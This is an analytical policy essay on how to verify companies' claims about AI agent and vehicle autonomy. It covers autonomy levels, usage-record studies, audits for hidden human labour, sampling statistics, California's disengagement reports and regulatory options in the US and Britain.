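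Three researchers rated each application as low, middle or high in autonomy on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how easily people can monitor it. They then agreed on a final rating. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, because their agents never consulted the user.

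The raters agreed fairly well about human involvement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less about the actions an application can take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools.

Some of the final ratings are also hard to reproduce. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that needs a person and others that don't. The scoring key puts such mixtures in the middle category, but the researchers rated GraphRAG low and Dream Team high. Even at the strictest setting, an agent that "always" asks for input can continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

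Code inspection can easily miss hidden workers, because the line of code that sends out an order may look the same whether a program or a call centre receives it. An inspector has to follow each outgoing request to its destination. The inspector should also look for possible signs of human work, such as job queues, screens designed for staff, and software that waits ten minutes for a reply that another program could give in a second. The inspector also has to confirm that the company is running the code it handed over.

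### Grading the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by what its user has to do. It illustrates its five levels with a user who wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises documents on request |
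| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the user can't take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

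To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation":

1. The tester chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is Level 5.
2. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its steps in the next round, then gives advice in the round after that, and so on.
3. The user keeps a log of the help.
4. The tester assigns a level according to the least help with which the agent passed.

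This can take five rounds, though a tester can save time by starting at the level that seems most likely. The result also depends on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks alone, 92% with approvals and 97% with advice. It is Level 5 if the pass mark is 80%, Level 4 if it is 90% and Level 3 if it is 95%. A company that advertises a level should also state the pass mark.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which a government body, non-profit or company would issue. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing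 any of them.

As designed, the certificate would do little about overstated autonomy, because it only sets a maximum level. A maximum helps limit risk, but even an agent that needs constant help stays below Level 5. A buyer also needs to know the minimum level at which the agent can still do the job, which an assisted evaluation could establish.

The test could also miss a hidden workforce, because Feng and colleagues count only whoever makes the original request as the user. To prevent this, the certifier could run the agent on its own computers, monitor every outgoing connection, and count help from anyone, not just the user.

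### Usage records

Records from real use are better evidence of who does the work. Anthropic used records of whole Claude Code sessions, which it could follow because Claude Code is its own product. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only individual actions, such as running code or sending a message. It took a random sample of 998,481 of these actions and used Claude to judge from the context whether a person was involved.

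By this method, 73% of the actions appeared to have a person in the loop. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many.

These estimates can overstate or understate human involvement. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. That is reasonable for people who appear in the records, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see a customer's staff reviewing the output later.

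The Claude Code records also show why the definition of "intervention" matters. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users therefore intervene more if only interruptions count, but probably much less if approvals count too.

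Running time is a poor substitute for either count. Anthropic found that the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It warns that a faster model would shorten turns even if human involvement stayed the same. If a model produced output 2.5 times as fast, a 45-minute turn could take as little as 18 minutes.

Collecting more data won't reveal people whose work the data doesn't record. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but records from inside one product can't show what its users do with the results elsewhere.

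An auditor can still use a model provider's records to test another company's claims. If a company says the AI in its shopping app completes 10,000 orders a day, it should be paying for enough computing to do that. A tiny bill would be strong evidence against the claim, but a large one would be only weak evidence for it, because the software might attempt every order and fail.

### Public documents

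Anyone can compare what companies have published, and researchers have done much of this work for AI agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first public database of deployed agents. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields of information on each of 30 widely used agents. These fields include the agent's level of autonomy, when it needs approval, and how users can monitor or stop it.

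The team used only public information and correspondence with developers. They tried some products to see their interfaces, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 developers made substantive comments.

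An index like this can't catch a company that lies consistently. But the team archived the web pages it cites, so there is a record of what each company said on a given date. That would help an investor or regulator notice if a company later changed its story. Where a company let customers configure their own agents, the team recorded the most capable version they could readily set up, so an entry may overstate the autonomy of the version most customers use.

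Staufer and colleagues also found that most agents don't identify themselves as AI to other people or websites by default. This makes a company's claims harder to check from the outside. A retailer looking at its own website traffic might not be able to tell whether a shopping app's orders came from software or from people in a call centre.

### An audit for hidden labour

To find out who did the work, an auditor needs access to the company's internal records. A thorough audit has six steps:

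1. Define the task and the intervention before looking at any data. An intervention should include any human action before delivery that changes the result or keeps the system waiting, even by contractors or staff at other companies. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to count abandoned tasks.
2. Draw a random sample from all the tasks in a period that has already ended, so that the company can't prepare. The full list should come from something the company has little reason to edit, such as payment records. If it came from the automation team, it might leave out the orders that went wrong.
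3. Trace each sampled task through the access logs, which record who opened or changed each file and when. An order that a worker's account opened for four minutes just before completion probably wasn't automatic. The auditor should also check for people who log in through accounts meant for software.
4. Compare the result with payroll and contractors' invoices.
5. Send the service a sudden burst of tasks and see how much it slows down.
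6. Cut off the workers' access and see what the software can finish alone.

The auditor also needs to test whether the logs record all the human work. The auditor can ask staff to complete 20 tasks by hand, then have a colleague who doesn't know which tasks they were look for them in the logs. If the colleague finds only ten, the logs are missing about half of the human work.

Invoices can reveal human work that nobody logged, because the workers still expect to be paid. Suppose a company handles 10,000 tasks a day, claims a 97% automation rate and says that each manual task takes five minutes. It should need people for 300 tasks a day, which is 25 hours of work, or about three full-time workers. If its contractor bills it for 100 workers a day, those workers could complete 9,600 tasks by hand. They may be doing something else, such as labelling old cases to train the next version, but then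 the company should be able to produce the labels. An invoice for three workers is good evidence for the claim if the auditor has seen all the invoices, but a supplier could describe labour as "software services", or a sister company could pay the workers.

Sending a burst of tasks can reveal hidden human work because people can't speed up as much as software can. Twenty workers who each need five minutes per task can finish four tasks a minute, so 200 extra tasks would take them at least 50 minutes. Software with enough computing power might finish all 200 almost at once. Software can have queues too, so a delay isn't proof of human work, but it is more suspicious if it is much longer at night or ends when a new shift starts. The burst must be unannounced, or the company can call in more staff.

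Cutting off the workers gives the clearest result, but it measures what the software can do alone, which may differ from what it did alone in service. Suppose that, according to the logs, people acted on 30% of tasks, but the software gets 90% right when nobody can help it. The automation rate in service was still 70%, even though the company could apparently have raised it. The auditor also has to check the quality of the results, because software working alone may finish every task but get many of them wrong.

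Neither of these tests is suitable for every live service. If an auditor sends 300 staged falls to a fall-alarm service, someone with a broken hip could wait longer for help. Auditors should test alarms on a separate copy of the system and vehicles on a closed track.

### How many tasks to sample

Suppose a company claims an automation rate of 97% and an auditor traces 200 random tasks. If the claim is true, about 6 of them should involve human work. The count will vary by chance, so the auditor needs to know how likely a higher count would be if the claim were true.

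| Tasks with human action, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least this many if the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 6 | 56% |
| 9 | 15% |
| 11 | 4% |
| 20 | About 3 in a million |

Finding 9 such tasks is no reason to accuse anyone, but finding 20 is strong evidence against the claim. For 20 tasks, the best estimate of the automation rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. Even then, the company may have measured badly or relied on a supplier's figure rather than lied.

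Finding exactly 6 supports the claim, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so people could be acting on anywhere from 1% to 6% of tasks. An investor estimating labour costs would want a larger sample.

Finding no human action in a sample of tasks doesn't prove that there is none in the rest. If people act on a share p of tasks, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of those tasks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so if an auditor finds no human action in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. In a service with a million tasks a month, that would be 10,000 tasks. In general, the upper limit after finding none in n tasks is about 3 ÷ n. To support a claim of 99.9% automation, an auditor would therefore need to check about 3,000 random tasks and find no human action in any of them.

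Missing logs can create more uncertainty than random sampling does. Suppose the auditor finds human action in 6 of the 200 tasks, but 14 others have no usable logs. The true count could be anywhere from 6, which matches the claim, to 20, which almost rules it out. The auditor should report both ends of the range, because otherwise a company could improve its result by losing logs.

These calculations also assume that the tasks are independent and that the sample covers the whole period. Two hundred tasks from one quiet afternoon are weak evidence about a month that included a holiday rush. Sampling easy and hard tasks separately also helps, since an overall rate of 97% could combine 99% on routine orders with 60% on unusual ones.

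### What went wrong with California's disengagement reports

A company can also improve its figures without improving its system by defining interventions narrowly, choosing easy tasks or picking a good period. California's experience with test vehicles illustrates all three. From 2014 the state required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report "disengagements" every year, and journalists and companies used the results to compare progress. The reports were never designed for that comparison, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

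The definition of a reportable disengagement left a lot of room for judgement. Under California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* quotes Waymo as telling the state that its cars left autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, and that it considered the vast majority of these routine. Automotive Fleet lists only 124 reportable disengagements for Waymo in 2016, over 635,868 miles. If "many thousands" meant 5,000, Waymo reported about one in 40 of them.

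Most of the others may have been routine, such as a driver taking the wheel at the end of a shift, but the company decided which ones counted as routine. Companies also understood the rule differently. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* notes that Cruise mostly listed "planned" disengagements, which it didn't have to report, and left out the unplanned ones that the rule required.

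Easy roads can improve the rate just as much. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. If 90% of its test miles are in the city, it averages one disengagement about every 1,100 miles. If 90% are on the motorway, it averages one about every 6,900 miles with the same software. Companies could also do their hardest testing in another state, because the reports covered only public roads in California. The reports didn't cover vehicles operating under deployment permits either, so the figures excluded the commercial services customers were using.

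Cruise's announcement of its 2020 results, quoted by The Robot Report, shows how much the choice of period matters. Cruise averaged one reportable disengagement every 28,520 miles over the whole year and one every 60,000-plus miles in the second half, and it had none in the last three months. The trend may have been real, but a reader who saw only the last figure might think the cars no longer needed help. If Cruise had driven 150,000 miles in those three months, zero disengagements would still have been consistent with a rate of one every 50,000 miles. The state's fixed reporting year made it harder to hide a bad quarter, though companies could still choose which quarter to publicise.

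Waymo responded to the same reports by saying that such metrics had "limited value" for judging its system or comparing companies. It was right, although Waymo (2019) had earlier publicised its own rate of one disengagement every 11,017 miles. Competing on this measure could also make testing more dangerous. Robohub notes that companies typically tell safety drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. A company that wanted a better figure could tell them to wait longer.

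The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed tightening the rule to require monthly reports of nearly all disengagements, even if a company later decided from a simulation that the driver hadn't needed to take over. The industry objected that many disengagements had little to do with safety. The department accepted this, and the regulations it adopted in April 2026 abolished the reports.

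According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report when a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised. These are probably better measures of safety, which is the department's job, but they are worse measures of autonomy. If a test driver takes over because the car is hesitating at a junction and nothing has malfunctioned, the company no longer has to report it. The rule on immobilised vehicles refers to manual intervention by a human driver or remote driver, so it seems to leave out cars that get moving again after advice from a remote assistant.

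A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing the total number of human actions, the reason for each, and the number of miles or tasks of each type. Readers could then exclude the routine actions themselves.

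## Whether autonomy claims should have to be verified

All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to give their intervention rates, so companies probably won't publish such detailed figures unless they are required to. Governments could continue to rely on fraud law, which punishes false claims after they are made. They could also make companies disclose their rates, require a certificate from an independent body, or stop companies selling a product as autonomous until a regulator approves it.

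### Who can demand evidence

Suppose an investor meets several start-ups that all claim a 95% automation rate, but some of them automate nothing. With the earlier figures, where each company charges $0.50 per task, an honest one makes $0.30 per task and a dishonest one loses $1.60. An investor who can't tell them apart should back them only if more than about 84% are honest. False claims can therefore cause honest companies to lose funding too.

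A good argument against compulsory audits is that an honest company has a reason to pay for one anyway, and an investor with $4 million to spend can insist on one. Nate's investors could have asked to trace a random sample of orders instead of relying on the founder's figure. But a shopper can't demand an audit before buying a pair of jeans, and a pedestrian has no contract with the company operating a robot on the pavement. The case for compulsory audits is strongest when the people a false claim could hurt can't insist on evidence themselves.

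Safety assessors need the evidence too. Feng and colleagues point out that some AI companies' safety frameworks treat a model as riskier once it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue. An agent that needs its user to approve one step would not count as completing the task alone, although with a single click from the user it could be as dangerous as an agent that does. Assessors therefore need to know what help a system gets, as well as whether it gets any.

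### Four policies compared

| Policy | Main cost | When it works | What it would probably have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud law | Low for honest companies, high for anyone in a lawsuit | Usually years after the claim | Presto's claims, and Nate's if the allegations are true |
| Compulsory disclosure | Keeping logs and publishing totals | Every quarter or year | Presto's uncounted remote workers, and the robotaxi companies' missing rates |
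| Third-party certification | An audit, with another after each major change | Before launch or soon after | Hidden workers at Nate and Presto, if the auditor traced real orders |
| Approval before sale | Testing, fees and delay | Before customers rely on the claim | The name "Full Self-Driving" on a car that needs supervision |

Fraud law is slow. Saniger gave an investor Nate's "success" rate in February 2020, and the SEC sued more than five years later, when the company had been closed for over two years. But an investigation can have an effect long before a ruling. Presto began correcting its statements in October 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, more than a year before the SEC's order. A bigger weakness than the delay is that the money has often gone by the time of a ruling, as it had at Air AI.

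A disclosure form would set a fixed definition, although a company willing to lie to investors could also lie on the form. If Presto had been required to report the share of orders on which any person acted, it couldn't have counted only restaurant staff, and the true figure for its original system would have been 100%. Proving that a figure is false would be much easier than proving that a phrase is misleading, and an employee who saw the real figure would know exactly what to report. Compulsory disclosure also covers companies that never mention their workers, which fraud law generally doesn't.

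Certification depends less on the company's honesty, because an outsider checks the records, but the outsider has to be honest too. A company that chooses and pays its own certifier can look for a lenient one, so a regulator would have to assign certifiers or inspect their work.

Approval gives a regulator the most influence, because the company can't sell the product as autonomous without it. California took over four years to rule on Tesla's advertising. In Europe, Tesla has renamed its system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the new name to the company's efforts to win approval there and in Britain. The disadvantage of requiring approval is that honest companies have to wait as long as dishonest ones.

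### Medical devices

In US medicine, autonomy is already something a regulator can examine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a diagnostic device for a stated role, which covers who will use it and for what purpose. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The relevant evidence for that role is the program's accuracy on its own. A trial in which doctors used it as an aid would have been much less informative, because they could have caught its mistakes.

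The American Medical Association makes a similar distinction in US doctors' billing codes, sorting AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An assistive program detects something that may matter, and an augmentative one also analyses or measures it. In both cases a doctor still has to interpret the result. An autonomous program interprets the data itself. These categories give insurers a financial reason to care who did the work, since an insurer that pays for an autonomous reading won't want to pay a doctor for the same reading.

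Neither arrangement would necessarily expose hidden labour. A trial before sale can't show whether the company later hires people to correct the results, and a billing code only describes what the device is supposed to do. The medical approach also suits a program with one job better than a general-purpose AI agent. A trial can test whether software recognises one eye disease, but no trial could cover everything that people ask an agent to do.

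### Britain's plan for vehicles

Britain will authorise vehicles as self-driving under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the Act's test only if it can travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car fails however well it drives, because its driver has to watch the road. The Act restricts what the company can claim about such a car, but the company can still sell it as driver assistance.

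The person monitoring a car doesn't have to be inside it, so a car would presumably fail the test for authorisation if a remote worker had to watch it continuously, ready to brake. Waymo's agents answer requests and don't continuously monitor any car, so their help probably wouldn't make a Waymo car fail. Authorisation would therefore assure passengers that nobody has to watch the car, though people might still help it.

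The government could still find out how often people help. The Act lets it require companies to collect and share information and, during an investigation, to hand over documents and make workers available for interview. A company might have to take reasonable steps to make a remote worker available who has no other connection to the United Kingdom, though the interview could take place by video.

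Giving the government false information that is relevant to safety would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum would rise to 14 years if someone died or was seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have shown to be a risk. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A false intervention rate might well meet that test, but a false statement about remote workers' wages probably wouldn't.

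None of this is available yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) still puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. The ten draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) don't explicitly mention driving without human monitoring, though the department considers it implicit. The omission shouldn't matter legally, because the Act's test includes driving without human monitoring. But the principles are meant to guide the people who assess vehicles, and mentioning it explicitly would have no downside.

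### What California's SB 53 prohibits

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, prohibits certain false statements by companies that develop the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection, contains two prohibitions:

- No frontier developer may say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk.
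- No large frontier developer may say anything materially false or misleading about how it implements, or whether it complies with, its own safety framework.

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

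Most autonomy claims fall outside both prohibitions. Nothing suggests that Nate or Presto ever trained a model of that size. Even a frontier developer wouldn't violate either prohibition by falsely advertising that its agent settles 95% of customer queries alone, because the claim isn't about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework.

An autonomy claim could violate SB 53 if it concerned one of the dangers the law lists. One is a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer would probably violate SB 53 if it said its model would need human help to carry out such an attack when it knew the model could act alone, or if it falsely said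 that people approved every dangerous action. SB 53 is therefore more useful against humanwashing than against overstated autonomy, although a developer that materially exaggerated such a danger could also violate it.

Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. The first prohibition also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no civil penalty for them.

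In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53. It expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill included independent audits but delayed that requirement until 2030 to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later California Legislature analysis records that amendments removed the audits. A shortage of qualified auditors would also be a problem for any compulsory certificate of autonomy.

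A comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a company can avoid making a false statement about catastrophic risk by saying nothing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A ban on false autonomy claims would need a similar duty to disclose, or companies might stop mentioning their workers.

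### Secrecy, cost and outdated definitions

Waymo called its intervention rate a trade secret, and the rate has some commercial value. A rival that knew how often Waymo's cars need help, and for how long, could estimate Waymo's labour costs, but wouldn't learn how the software works. A regulator could limit the damage by publishing a range, such as 90–95%, and keeping the exact figure confidential.

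Another possible compromise is the rule in SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they have to publish. They must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for autonomy claims would achieve little if companies could remove the automation rate itself. A company that advertises its rate has a particularly weak case for secrecy, because it has already chosen to make a figure public.

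Cost is a more serious objection. Suppose an auditor charges $150 an hour and takes 15 minutes to trace each order. A sample of 200 orders would cost $7,500, before any work on payroll or missing logs. That is trivial for a company raising $40 million, but it is 15% of revenue for a business that takes in $50,000 a year. Feng and colleagues compare autonomy certificates to the security certificates that websites use. This comparison understates the cost, since a computer can check a website's settings in seconds but can't easily find an unrecorded call centre.

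The obvious way to spare small firms the cost of verification is to exempt them. SB 53 does this by revenue for some of its duties, but a revenue threshold would also exempt start-ups that have raised a lot of money and earned little. The amount a company has raised would be a better threshold for claims to investors. Britain is considering other ways to help small companies. In the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the government says it wants an authorisation procedure that doesn't limit competition, and suggests that a company could use insurance or an overdraft to show that it is financially sound. This would help a small company qualify but wouldn't make its testing cheaper.

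Definitions can also become outdated, some sooner than others. "The share of orders on which no person acted" means the same thing whatever technology fills the orders. But a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations can lose its relevance within a few years, so SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, and it would be sensible to require the same for autonomy rules.

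Certificates may go out of date quickly. If a company updates its software every two weeks and certification takes six, it will always be selling an uncertified version. Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker renewal after minor changes. Somebody then has to decide which changes are minor, a question the British government is also asking about software updates to authorised vehicles.

### Whether disclosure would discourage useful help

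A company that has to publish its intervention rate may try to lower it by giving less help. Suppose two robotaxi companies each complete 100,000 trips a month:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with remote help | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cars stranded for over ten minutes | 50 | 400 |
| Remote workers on duty | 20 | 4 |

If the companies publish only the number of trips that involved human help, B looks far more autonomous, and A has a reason to copy it. If they publish all three figures, readers can see that B's cars get stranded eight times as often, possibly because too few people are available to help. Reporting outcomes and staffing with the rate therefore answers much of the objection when the harm from too little help is common enough to count.

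Judging a company by its record doesn't work as well for rare harms. Suppose cutting remote help doubles a company's injury crashes from one to two per million miles. If the company drives a million miles a year, it has a 41% chance of having no more than one such crash that year, so its record could easily look as good as that of a company that gives more help. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target partly because early deployments in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results.

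Publishing staffing figures can also encourage companies to employ too few remote workers. Companies already have a financial reason to cut these workers, and they would have another if investors saw a large remote team as a sign of weak technology. Regulators could reduce this pressure by collecting detailed figures privately and publishing only outcomes, but investors and customers would then know less about how autonomous the company's cars are. Regulators could also monitor how many requests for help go unanswered. Because a company could set its cars to ask less often, regulators would also need to test when the cars ask for help.

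### Matching the policy to the use

Ordinary fraud and advertising law is probably enough for most claims about a shopping app. If a worker orders the wrong size of jeans, the customer can return them, and requiring a regulator to approve every such app would be excessive. A narrow disclosure rule would still be worthwhile. The app should have to tell customers if people may read their orders, and any automation rate it advertises should account for everyone who acts on an order, including contractors. Professional investors can pay for their own audits, but a company that sells shares to the public should have to publish its automation rate if its business depends on that rate.

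The case for compulsory checks is even weaker for the computer mouse falsely labelled as having AI. Von Felten and colleagues want more accountability for claims about AI products, and propose their clicking test as a way to audit devices with AI labels. A consumer group could run that test cheaply. Since the false labels had no detectable effect on performance, requiring every manufacturer to pay for the test would be hard to justify.

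A company should need approval before it can sell a vehicle as self-driving, because a false claim can kill someone who never chose to rely on it. The company should also have to report regularly afterwards, since software and staffing change. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that remote help needs much stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver on board. That is a good reason to base the rules on how a company operates its cars as well as on what the cars can do.

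An autonomous diagnostic device should need approval for a similar reason. A patient with a false negative result may go home and miss treatment. The maker should also have to tell the regulator if staff start checking results after the device goes on sale. Otherwise the regulator would credit the device with the staff's work.

Some services, such as fall alarms for older people, need more than disclosure but don't clearly need a regulator's permission. Customers can't safely test a fall alarm in an emergency, but an independent certifier could check who answers the alarms and how well they handle many at once.

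AI agents are the hardest to classify because the same product might order groceries for one customer and screen patients for another, and the risks are very different. A single approval or certification covering every use would be too strict for groceries or too lax for patient screening. It would make more sense to leave grocery orders to general law and require clinics to use a version that a regulator has reviewed for screening.
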